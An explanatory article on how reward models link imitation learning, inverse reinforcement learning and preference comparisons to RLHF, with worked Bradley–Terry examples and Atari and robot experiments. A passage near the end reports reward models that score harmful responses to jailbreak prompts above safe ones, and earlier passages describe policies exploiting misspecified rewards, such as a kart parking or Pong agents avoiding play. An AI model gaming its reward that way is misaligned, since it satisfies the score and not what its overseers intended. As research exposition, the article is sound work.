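# How reward models connect learning from demonstrations to ChatGPT

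## Learning a reward from demonstrations

A reward model is a neural network trained to score behaviour roughly as a person would. A second system then learns to behave in ways that score highly. OpenAI used reward models to train InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following language model, and then ChatGPT. Before the idea was applied to text, researchers in robotics and game playing turned to it because they had algorithms that could raise a score by trial and error, but had tasks for which nobody could write a scoring rule. One early solution was to work out the rule from examples of people doing the task.

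A racing game can illustrate the basic terms. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) trained a program to steer a kart in the game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space, where a badly steered kart falls off the edge. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the image on the screen. The *action* is a steering position between −1 and 1, which the program picks five times a second. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities over actions. Today it is usually a neural network, but in this experiment it was a simple linear formula. Running the policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, here one lap. The *reward* is a number attached to each step, for example −1 whenever the kart falls off and 0 otherwise. The *return*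 is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, so a lap with three falls would have a return of −3.

Reinforcement learning is a family of algorithms that adjust a policy to raise its expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories it might produce. The resulting policy can only be as good as the reward. For example, the kart in the experiment moved at a fixed speed, but if it had a brake and the reward stayed the same, it could maximize its return by parking.

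A reward for driving on real roads is much harder to specify. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list what it might have to cover: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everybody outside the car. Someone has to measure each of these and decide how to weigh them against each other, such as how many minutes of delay one near miss is worth. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators will give different answers, and Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure which of two reward functions serves them better. Existing standards don't help much either. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looked at two safety standards for road vehicles, ISO 26262 and SOTIF, and found no definition of safety in either that a designer could turn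 into a reward.

Much of the value of a drive depends on whether the car reaches its destination, so the learning algorithm gets little feedback until the end. Designers therefore add small rewards for habits that usually accompany good driving. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found that 13 did this, for instance by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of the lane or steering straight. One penalised lane changes, so a car would lose points for moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

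It is also hard to write a reward function for answering questions well. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, list helpfulness, harmlessness and summary quality among the things that are hard to express this way. A reward for length or polite phrases would have the same flaw as the lane-centre reward. But people can usually write a decent answer, just as they can usually drive, which makes it appealing to learn from *demonstrations*, examples of the task being done by a person or another agent.

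### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which doesn't use a reward. It records the states the expert met and the actions the expert took, then trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the action from the state. Training usually maximises the average of log π(a | s), the log-probability that the policy π gives to the expert's action a in state s.

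Ross and colleagues tried this on the kart with a human expert driving, and the policy kept falling off the track. More laps from the expert did not help. A good driver stays near the middle of the track, so the laps were all very similar and showed little about how to get back from the edge. The same problem appeared in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The cloned Mario would get stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in.

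The underlying problem is that the policy's own actions decide which states it meets next. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy departs from the expert's action, averaged over the states the *expert* visits, and let T be the number of steps. With a cost of at most 1 per step, the bound is:

expected cost of the clone ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε

At each of the T steps, there is a chance of about ε that the kart makes its first slip. It may then be somewhere no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, making up to T mistakes. Over all T steps, the expected number of mistakes is therefore up to about T × ε × T, which is where the T² comes from.

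The worst case does occur for some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the previous one, and always sees the correct previous item in training. If each bit in a string must repeat the last, one mistake makes every later bit wrong until a second mistake reverses it. With an error rate of one in a thousand and sequences of 100 items, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 for 100 independent predictions at the same error rate.

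Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. It trains a policy on the expert's runs, lets that policy drive, and records the states it reaches. It then asks the expert for the right action in each state, adds the answers to the data, retrains on everything, and repeats. Now ε is the error rate on the *learner's* states, and the extra cost is at most about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the total grows with T instead of T². If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The kart could recover from mistakes, and after 15 rounds of one lap each, the DAgger policy never fell off the track.

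*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) qualifies the T² bound, which was for years the standard argument against plain cloning. It re-analyses cloning with the log-probability objective given above, assuming an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, a policy class flexible enough to contain that expert, and one set of parameters shared across all time steps. Under those conditions, the gap between clone and expert grows only linearly with the length of the task, and correcting the learner on its own states cannot improve on that without further assumptions. Quadratic growth can still occur when the expert acts partly at random. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not widen as the task got longer. The theorem probably doesn't cover the kart, because a linear formula applied to a 25-by-19-pixel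 image can hardly reproduce a human driver. Compounding error therefore no longer looks inevitable in imitation learning, and its severity depends on the task and the policy.

### Language models as policies

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), so it is a policy in the sense above. Sun and van der Schaar illustrate this with the prompt "The color of the sky". The state is the text so far, the action is the next token ("is", then "blue"), and the new state is the old text with that token added. A trajectory is the prompt with its finished response. Everything in the racing game has a counterpart here except the reward, which has not been supplied. In *pretraining*, developers train the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of existing text. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT),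 they continue the same training on a much smaller set of prompts with good written responses. Both stages raise the log-probability of the token that came next, given the tokens before it, which is the behavioural cloning objective applied to text instead of steering.

The kart's problem may also affect language models, because during SFT the model always continues from somebody else's correct text, while in use it continues from its own. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which trains models to operate websites, writes the SFT loss as behavioural cloning and repeats the T² warning. Foster and colleagues found in simplified language-generation experiments that performance was largely independent of length, though they call these results more nuanced than the ones on robots and games.

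There is more direct evidence of a mismatch for models that carry out tasks over many steps. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) compared training exercises for a student model that imitates a stronger teacher. The exercises contained an uncorrected error 82.7–85.0% of the time when the student had produced the earlier steps, but only 14.0–19.1% of the time when the teacher had. A student that trains only on the teacher's histories therefore gets little practice at recovery, like the kart. DAgger has come back into use to address this. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies it to such models, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) traces a family of current training methods to the same motivation. However, *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) states that correcting the learner in its own states stops errors from compounding only if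 the expert's action in those states is worth copying.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to infer the expert's goal, whereas cloning only copies the expert's actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds a policy, while IRL starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The learned reward is meant to carry over to situations where no demonstration exists. For example, a kart at the edge of the track has no expert action to copy, but if the learned reward penalises falling, reinforcement learning can find the way back.

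*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. That set is large. It includes a reward of 0 for everything, because every lap then has a return of 0, which makes the expert's lap optimal along with every lap that ends in the void. Brown's lecture *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences* adds that a constant reward works just as well, and that multiplying a correct reward by any positive number or adding a constant to it leaves the same behaviour optimal. Excluding constant rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a reward of +1 for doing exactly what the expert did, and 0 otherwise, also fits the demonstrations perfectly but contains no information about why the expert acted that way.

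Another approach is to aim for good behaviour without finding the true reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, measurable properties such as the number of falls or the distance covered. If the learner's average feature totals equal the expert's, then their expected returns are also equal, whatever the weights are. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this fact to build an algorithm and showed that it comes close to the expert's performance on the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

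But many different policies can match the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, which means the one that spreads probability as evenly as the match allows and so adds no preferences beyond those in the data. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a trajectory then takes this form:

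P(trajectory) = exp(R) / Z

Here R is the total reward along the trajectory, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible trajectory, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the only possible trajectories are three routes with total rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so Z is 11.11 and the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and a trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is 2.72 times as likely. The demonstrator therefore no longer has to be perfect, only more likely to choose trajectories with higher rewards.

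The algorithm finds the reward by adjusting the weights to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, which means raising R − log Z for each demonstrated trajectory. If every trajectory scores 0, all laps are equally likely, and the expert's tidy laps are very improbable. A penalty for falling makes them more probable, so the algorithm moves away from the all-zero reward. Some ambiguity remains, because adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward multiplies exp(R) and Z by the same factor, which cancels and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

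Z takes the most computation because it sums over every possible trajectory, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Even if the kart's steering had only three positions and a lap took 1,000 steps, there would be 3^1000, or about 10^477, possible action sequences. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible responses of just 100 tokens. Z also depends on the weights, so it changes every time the algorithm adjusts them.

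Ziebart and colleagues avoided the enumeration by working backwards from the end of the journey, one state at a time, and adding up the contributions of all onward routes at each state. This works if you can list the states and know where each action leads. They could do both because their states were the more than 300,000 road segments around Pittsburgh. Even so, they considered only reasonably good paths to speed up the computation. They learned what drivers seemed to value in a route from GPS records of 25 taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles. Their predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes drivers took, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed everyone takes the fastest route.

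Maximum-entropy methods came to dominate the field. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a later variant the most popular formulation of IRL. But Z can't be computed exactly for screen images or text, because there are too many possibilities to list, so researchers usually estimate it from a sample of trajectories. In one common scheme, which Brown describes, they sample from the current policy, update the reward a little, update the policy a little, and repeat. Every improvement to the reward therefore requires more reinforcement learning.

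### The demonstrator's level as a limit

If the human demonstrator falls off the track twice a lap, maximum-entropy IRL adjusts the weight on falls until the learner's expected number of falls is also two. Ziebart and colleagues correctly present this match as a guarantee that the learner performs as well as the demonstrator, but it also guarantees that the learner does no better.

You could maximise the inferred reward instead of matching the demonstrator. If falls carry a negative weight, that may well produce a cleaner lap. But the weights come from the demonstrations. If the driver clumsily clips the barrier on every bend, the algorithm's best explanation is that the driver likes clipping barriers. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) calls this a critical flaw of existing IRL, which looks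 for a reward that makes the demonstrator appear near-optimal rather than the intention behind a possibly poor performance. The paper notes one exception, which Syed and Schapire proved in 2008. A learner can beat the demonstrator if it is told beforehand which features are good and which are bad, but someone then has to write down a good part of the reward by hand.

Cloning and SFT have the same limit. A language model that imitates written answers learns the writers' errors and evasions along with their knowledge, because nothing in the training data marks one answer as better than another. Collecting more demonstrations of the same quality doesn't fix this. Brown and colleagues instead asked for a ranking of the laps from worst to best, which even a poor driver can often provide.

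## What a ranking reveals about a reward

Suppose a mediocre driver ranks recordings of three laps from best to worst: lap A has one fall, lap B has two and lap C has three. The driver only has to judge that A was better than B and B better than C, not that any of them was good. Any reward that fits the ranking must give A a higher return than B, and B a higher return than C. A reward of 0 for everything no longer fits, but a penalty for each fall does. That penalty also gives a clean lap a higher return than all three, although nobody has driven one, so a learner that maximises this reward could become better than the driver.

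Judges make mistakes and disagree, so the method also has to handle conflicting comparisons. The most common kind of reward model does this with a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model is familiar from sport, where it turns match results into ratings. It assumes that each competitor has a single score and that the one with the higher score usually wins, but not always. In a reward model, the competitors are trajectories, or responses to the same prompt, and a judge decides the match. If r(A) is the score of answer A, then:

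P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives an equivalent form:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. If answers A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, A beats B with probability σ(1) = 0.731 and beats C with probability σ(2) = 0.881.

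In training, the judgements are known and the scores are not, so the algorithm looks for the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable. If the judgements are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Training algorithms conventionally minimise a loss, so a minus sign goes in front. The loss for one comparison, which Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives step by step, is:

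loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

When a judge prefers A to B, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. When a judge prefers A to C, the loss is only 0.127, because the scores already made that result more likely. If the judge instead prefers C to A, the loss is 2.127.

Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite result. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model gives A a 0.731 probability of winning, so the push is 0.269 when A wins and 0.731 when B wins. If A wins 731 of 1,000 comparisons, the pushes cancel, because 731 × 0.269 = 269 × 0.731, and the gap stays at 1.

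The gap between two scores therefore measures how reliably judges pick one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. If two answers differ only in a spelling mistake, every judge may choose the correct one. The gap then keeps growing during training because no judgment favours the misspelled answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) add a small penalty on large scores in their analysis, because without it there may be no best fit.

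As in maximum-entropy IRL, adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities and losses unchanged. The scores become 7, 6 and 5, but the gaps between them stay the same. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing on its own. If judges only compare answers to the same prompt, the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, so a 3 for a recipe and a 1 for tax advice don't show which answer is better. Doubling every score, however, widens the gap between A and B from 1 to 2 and raises the probability that A wins from 0.731 to 0.881.

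Reward models also have far fewer comparisons per response than sports ratings have per player. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with a public ranking of 130 chatbots based on more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per chatbot. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in just one comparison, which is far too little to rate it separately. A neural network can still score it because it computes scores from features of the text, so one comparison also affects the scores of similar responses. Sun and colleagues proved that the differences between the network's scores approach the true differences as the number of comparisons grows, provided that the Bradley–Terry model holds and the true score changes smoothly with the features.

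They also found no mathematical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt. In their experiments, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were of similar quality. But the judges were existing reward models, which can score any answer on a common scale. A person, however, might struggle to say whether a decent recipe is better than a slightly flawed proof.

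### Two options instead of every possible one

In the earlier example of maximum-entropy IRL, three routes with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 had probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the third route is closed, rescaling the other two probabilities to add up to 1 gives 73.1% and 26.9%, the Bradley–Terry probabilities for A and B. Both methods assume that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(reward), but a demonstrator chooses from every possible trajectory and a judge chooses from two. Z therefore shrinks from a sum over all trajectories to two terms that a network can calculate directly. Researchers don't need to estimate Z by sampling from a policy, so they can finish training the reward before they start reinforcement learning.

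In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) extended the same assumption to many other kinds of feedback:

P(choice) = exp(β × r(choice)) / sum of exp(β × r(option)) over all the options

The number β represents how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the option with the highest reward. To apply the formula, a designer must specify which options the person had and which robot behaviour each option stands for. For example, a person who switches a robot off could have left it running. Switching it off stands for the robot's movements so far followed by standing still, and leaving it on stands for the rest of the planned movement. The robot can therefore treat the switch-off as a comparison in which the person preferred standing still. Jeon and colleagues set out the options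 and behaviours for about ten types of feedback, including physical corrections, spoken instructions and the state in which people leave a room.

A comparison is easier to interpret than a demonstration, but usually contains less information. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration of the same route rules out more reward functions, because the alternatives include routes that never reach the goal. However, the robot knows both options in a comparison, while with a demonstration it has to assume which alternatives the person had, and it may infer the wrong reward if it assumes the wrong ones.

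### Splitting a ranking into pairs

A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, because each response can be paired with K−1 others and this counts every pair twice. Ranking 4 responses gives 6 pairs, and ranking 9 gives 36. OpenAI split its rankings into pairs like these for InstructGPT.

These pairs are not independent, because a judge who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471 for the order A, B, C. But treating the pairs as independent also gives a combined probability of 0.127 to two results that no ranking can produce: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse of all three.

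The *Plackett–Luce model* avoids this by treating the ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on, each time in proportion to exp(reward). For three responses:

P(A, then B, then C) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))) × exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)))

With the same scores this is 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. If there are only two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

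*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two methods for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If judges choose as the Plackett–Luce model assumes, both methods find the true weights given enough data. For large datasets, the whole-ranking method gives less variable estimates, so the pairwise method wastes some of the data. But people find it hard to hold many items in mind, and the paper cites a recommendation to ask for preferences over no more than seven.

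### Preferences that go in a circle

The Bradley–Terry model places all the answers on one scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. A group of people can break this rule even when each member is consistent. Suppose a third of the judges rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) use this example, known as Condorcet's paradox. They prove that, if there are no ties, a reward function can agree with every majority only when the majority preferences contain no cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that a single person's preferences can also be cyclic when different qualities decide different comparisons.

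A Bradley–Terry model needs a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69, to reproduce odds of two to one. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each at those odds. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, add up the gaps around this cycle. The preferences require a total of 3 log 2, or about 2.08, but the gaps add up to zero for any three scores. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicts the two-to-one odds correctly, a difference small enough to miss in a noisy dataset.

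Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that if judges compare every pair equally often and there is unlimited data, the fitted scores rank the answers by their average win rate against the others. In the circle, every answer has an average win rate of 50%, so all three tie. The tie seems reasonable, since nothing in the data favours any of the three, but it means the reward doesn't reflect the two-to-one majorities.

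Cycles are not rare in theory. Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three answers and found that about 6% produced a cycle. They also proved that if at least three judges rank at random, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the answers approaches 1 exponentially as the number of answers grows. The same holds if some answers are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity are bounded.

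These results assume that judges rank answers largely at random, so they don't show how often real judges of chatbot answers produce cycles. A cycle may also be harmless. In another example from Liu and colleagues, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, with 51–53% of the vote. The fourth also has the highest average win rate, so a Bradley–Terry reward would correctly rank it first. But in their model, the probability that one answer beats all the others falls towards zero as the number of answers grows. With three judges, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers.

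A more powerful network can't remove a cycle, and may expose one. Dong and colleagues imagine a network that can't distinguish A from C and so has to score them equally. A richer network can distinguish them, but it then has to fit all three comparisons in the cycle, and it can't fit them all either. In tests on synthetic data and three real datasets (ratings of jokes, ratings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers), the total error was often lowest with a representation of intermediate size. Richer features aren't harmful in themselves, because a richer network could always ignore the extra detail and reproduce the simpler network's scores. Where the fit got worse, the cause must therefore lie in the fitting, for instance limited data or restrictions on the scores.

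Some newer models drop the single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one called GPM, which gives each answer a list of numbers and calculates each preference from both answers' lists. With two numbers per answer, A, B and C can sit evenly spaced around a circle, each beating the next. A policy can't simply maximise such a preference, because whether an answer wins depends on its opponent. *Nash learning from human feedback* instead trains a policy to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent. As *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains, no other policy can then beat it more than half the time. In the circle example, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. If one answer beats all the others, the policy always gives that one.

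### Judges who want different things

If 73% of judges choose A over B, there are at least two possible explanations. Every judge may have the same slight preference for A and choose B by mistake 27% of the time, or 73% may firmly prefer A while 27% firmly prefer B. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that each answer has a true score, that each judge adds a personal bias to it, and that the differences between biases follow the bell-shaped logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, disagreement is noise around the true scores. If the judges want different things, there is no true score that they share, and the fitted score is a compromise between their preferences.

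Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which aids students from low-income families. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Including it gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user. But it wins only 20% of the comparisons, so its score is 1.39 lower than that of leaving it out, because the comparisons record which option each user prefers but not how much it matters to them.

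The average win rate, which determines the order of the fitted scores, has long been known in voting theory as the *Borda count*. In a Borda election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. A candidate can therefore finish ahead of a rival that most voters prefer. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two answers. B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so the reward model scores B above A even though 60% of the judges prefer A.

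If C had not been in the dataset, A would have ranked above B. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers collected. The 60% could also get the result they want by lying. If they ranked B last, behind C, B's average would fall to 40%, C's would be 50%, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives judges an incentive to misreport their preferences.

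The Borda count isn't necessarily a bad rule. In this example nobody ranks B last, and many people would accept it as a compromise. The rule also limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note could be good or bad depending on the case. But developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model use this rule whether or not they meant to. When the hidden differences between judges affect all answers in the same random way, the fitted order matches the order of average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can recover that order in every case from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

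They tested the effect of mixed aims on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Judges chose the more helpful answer in one half of the dataset and the less harmful answer in the other. The researchers showed the reward models pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on helpfulness gave the harmful response the higher score 52.4% of the time. Training only on harmlessness reduced this to 3.7%, but that model did no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time.

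As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that the judgements behind it conflict. In the best version, ranking answers by the low end of the range reduced the rate of harmful choices to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model. The researchers only tested how the models scored ready-made responses, and did not train a chatbot on the scores.

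Whole rankings can reveal disagreements that don't show up in separate pairs. Suppose half the judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if all the judges ranked at random. But the whole rankings would look different from random ones, because only two of the six possible orders occur. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a general version of this result by Qin and colleagues. When judges differ, pairwise comparisons can't identify the mixture of their preferences, so rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Splitting rankings into pairs and pooling them therefore loses information that can matter more than the statistical efficiency Zhu and colleagues measured.

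### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model often doesn't need accurate probabilities. To pick the best of several answers, it only has to rank them correctly, a property they call *order consistency*. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 lead to the same choice as scores of 100, 1 and 0. So it matters much less whether judges' errors follow the exact distribution that Bradley–Terry assumes.

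They tested this with a simpler method: training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, based on that answer alone. The classifier's output is the score. In more than 12,000 runs, they used both kinds of reward model to pick the best of 500 answers from language models. The classifiers generally did better. Bradley–Terry did better only when fewer than 10% of the training labels were wrong, and the error rates in the tests ranged from 5% to 38%. Reward models therefore don't need the Bradley–Terry formula, though it is convenient.

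The argument is limited because the simulated judges all used the same underlying score with random errors added, so the experiments involved no cycles or conflicting aims. There is no right order to recover in a cycle, where majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and someone has to decide whose order to use when judges want different things.

The size of the gaps between scores matters when reinforcement learning averages over several answers. If answers A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, a policy that always gives B has an average score of 1, and so does a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time. Raising A's score to 3 makes the second policy better, and lowering it to 1.5 makes the first better, but the ranking of the answers stays the same. The scale of the scores also matters if training subtracts a penalty from the reward, as it did for InstructGPT, because a larger scale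 makes the penalty count for less.

A mostly correct ranking can still put the wrong action first, and the policy will choose that action. Zhu and colleagues constructed a four-action problem where choosing the action with the highest fitted score falls short of the best action by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons there are. This happens because an action that rarely appears in the data can get too high a score by chance. In their example, ranking actions by a cautious lower estimate of the score fixes this by lowering the scores of actions with little evidence.

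## Reward models trained on ranked behaviour in games and simulated robots

Atari video games and simulated robots are convenient for testing learned rewards because the simulator already keeps a score. Researchers can hide the score during training, train the system on comparisons alone, and then check the result against the score. They can also have a program judge by picking whichever recording earned more points. These *synthetic* judgements take little effort to collect and contain no mistakes, so comparing them with human judgements shows how much human errors and tastes affect the result.

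### Comparing clips during training

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very unhuman body. Their system starts with a policy that acts at random and an untrained reward network. Three processes then run at the same time:

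1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise the total reward that the network predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared, in which case the system discards the pair.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward network to the judgements collected so far.

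The network assigns a number to each moment of a clip, and the sum of these numbers is the clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula. The judge never says which moment mattered, so the network has to learn this from many clips.

In their one change to the formula, the researchers assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious. If one clip's total is 1 higher than the other's, the predicted probability of preferring it is 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708 instead of 0.731. However large the difference, the probability stays below 0.95, so a single wrong answer can't add more than about 3.0 (−log 0.05) to the loss.

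They also trained an *ensemble* of three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the judgements, and averaged the outputs. The ensemble helped choose which clips people compared. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, predicted the winner of each pair with each network, and showed people the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most. If all three networks predict the same winner, a human answer probably adds little. But the difference between predictions is a crude measure of how useful an answer will be, and in some tasks this method gave worse results than choosing pairs at random.

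Christiano and colleagues tested the system on eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 human judgements each, and seven Atari games, with 5,500 each. Most of the judges were contractors, who received a short description of the task and, for Atari, played the game for five minutes first. Their instructions for each pair were to "select the one in which better things happen". Each choice took three to five seconds, so teaching one task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. The judges gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. The researchers estimated that an Atari game cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 in computing.

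On the robot tasks, training with 700 judgements worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning on the true score. With 1,400 synthetic judgements, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one, perhaps because it rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a reward. The Atari results were more mixed. In Pong and Beam Rider, a shooting game, synthetic judgements matched or came close to training on the true score. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, human judgements never got the policy past the first level, possibly because the clips were too short for people to follow.

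In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human judgements did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the true score. A policy that drives at random rarely passes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, but the judges tended to favour any progress towards passing one. Their judgements supplied the small rewards for promising behaviour that designers would otherwise have to write by hand. Each of these results from human judgements comes from a single training run, though, so small differences mean little.

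The researchers then taught behaviours for which nobody had written a score. A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, a policy learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with the other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching.

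They also tried collecting all the judgements before training began, which worked badly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. Early clips show only what an early policy does, so judgements of them provide little information about the situations a better policy will reach. The cloned kart had a similar problem, because its demonstrations didn't cover the edge of the track.

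### Starting from demonstrations

In some games, a policy that starts at random does almost nothing worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has to make a long series of correct moves through a maze of rooms before scoring at all, so in most pairs of clips neither is better. Comparisons also convey information slowly, at an estimated few hundred bits per hour. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), the source of that estimate, therefore combined comparisons with demonstrations.

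An expert game tester first played a few rounds of each game, and the policy learned to imitate them. Judges then compared clips of this policy's play, and the reward model learned from their answers, which were synthetic in most runs. Reinforcement learning improved the policy while the judging continued. In some runs, the system also created comparisons by pairing a clip from the expert with a clip from the first policy and marking the expert's as better. The full schedule had 6,800 judgements per game, 500 of them before reinforcement learning began. The judged clips covered at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps.

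The method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games according to the abstract, and in every game except Private Eye according to the results section. It was superhuman in two games, meaning that it scored higher than the game tester. In Pong, the trained policy scored 19 and the tester averaged −8. In Enduro, the policy scored about 1,200 and the tester averaged 641. Training on comparisons without demonstrations made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Enduro, however, demonstrations hurt performance because training kept pulling the policy towards the demonstrator's mediocre driving.

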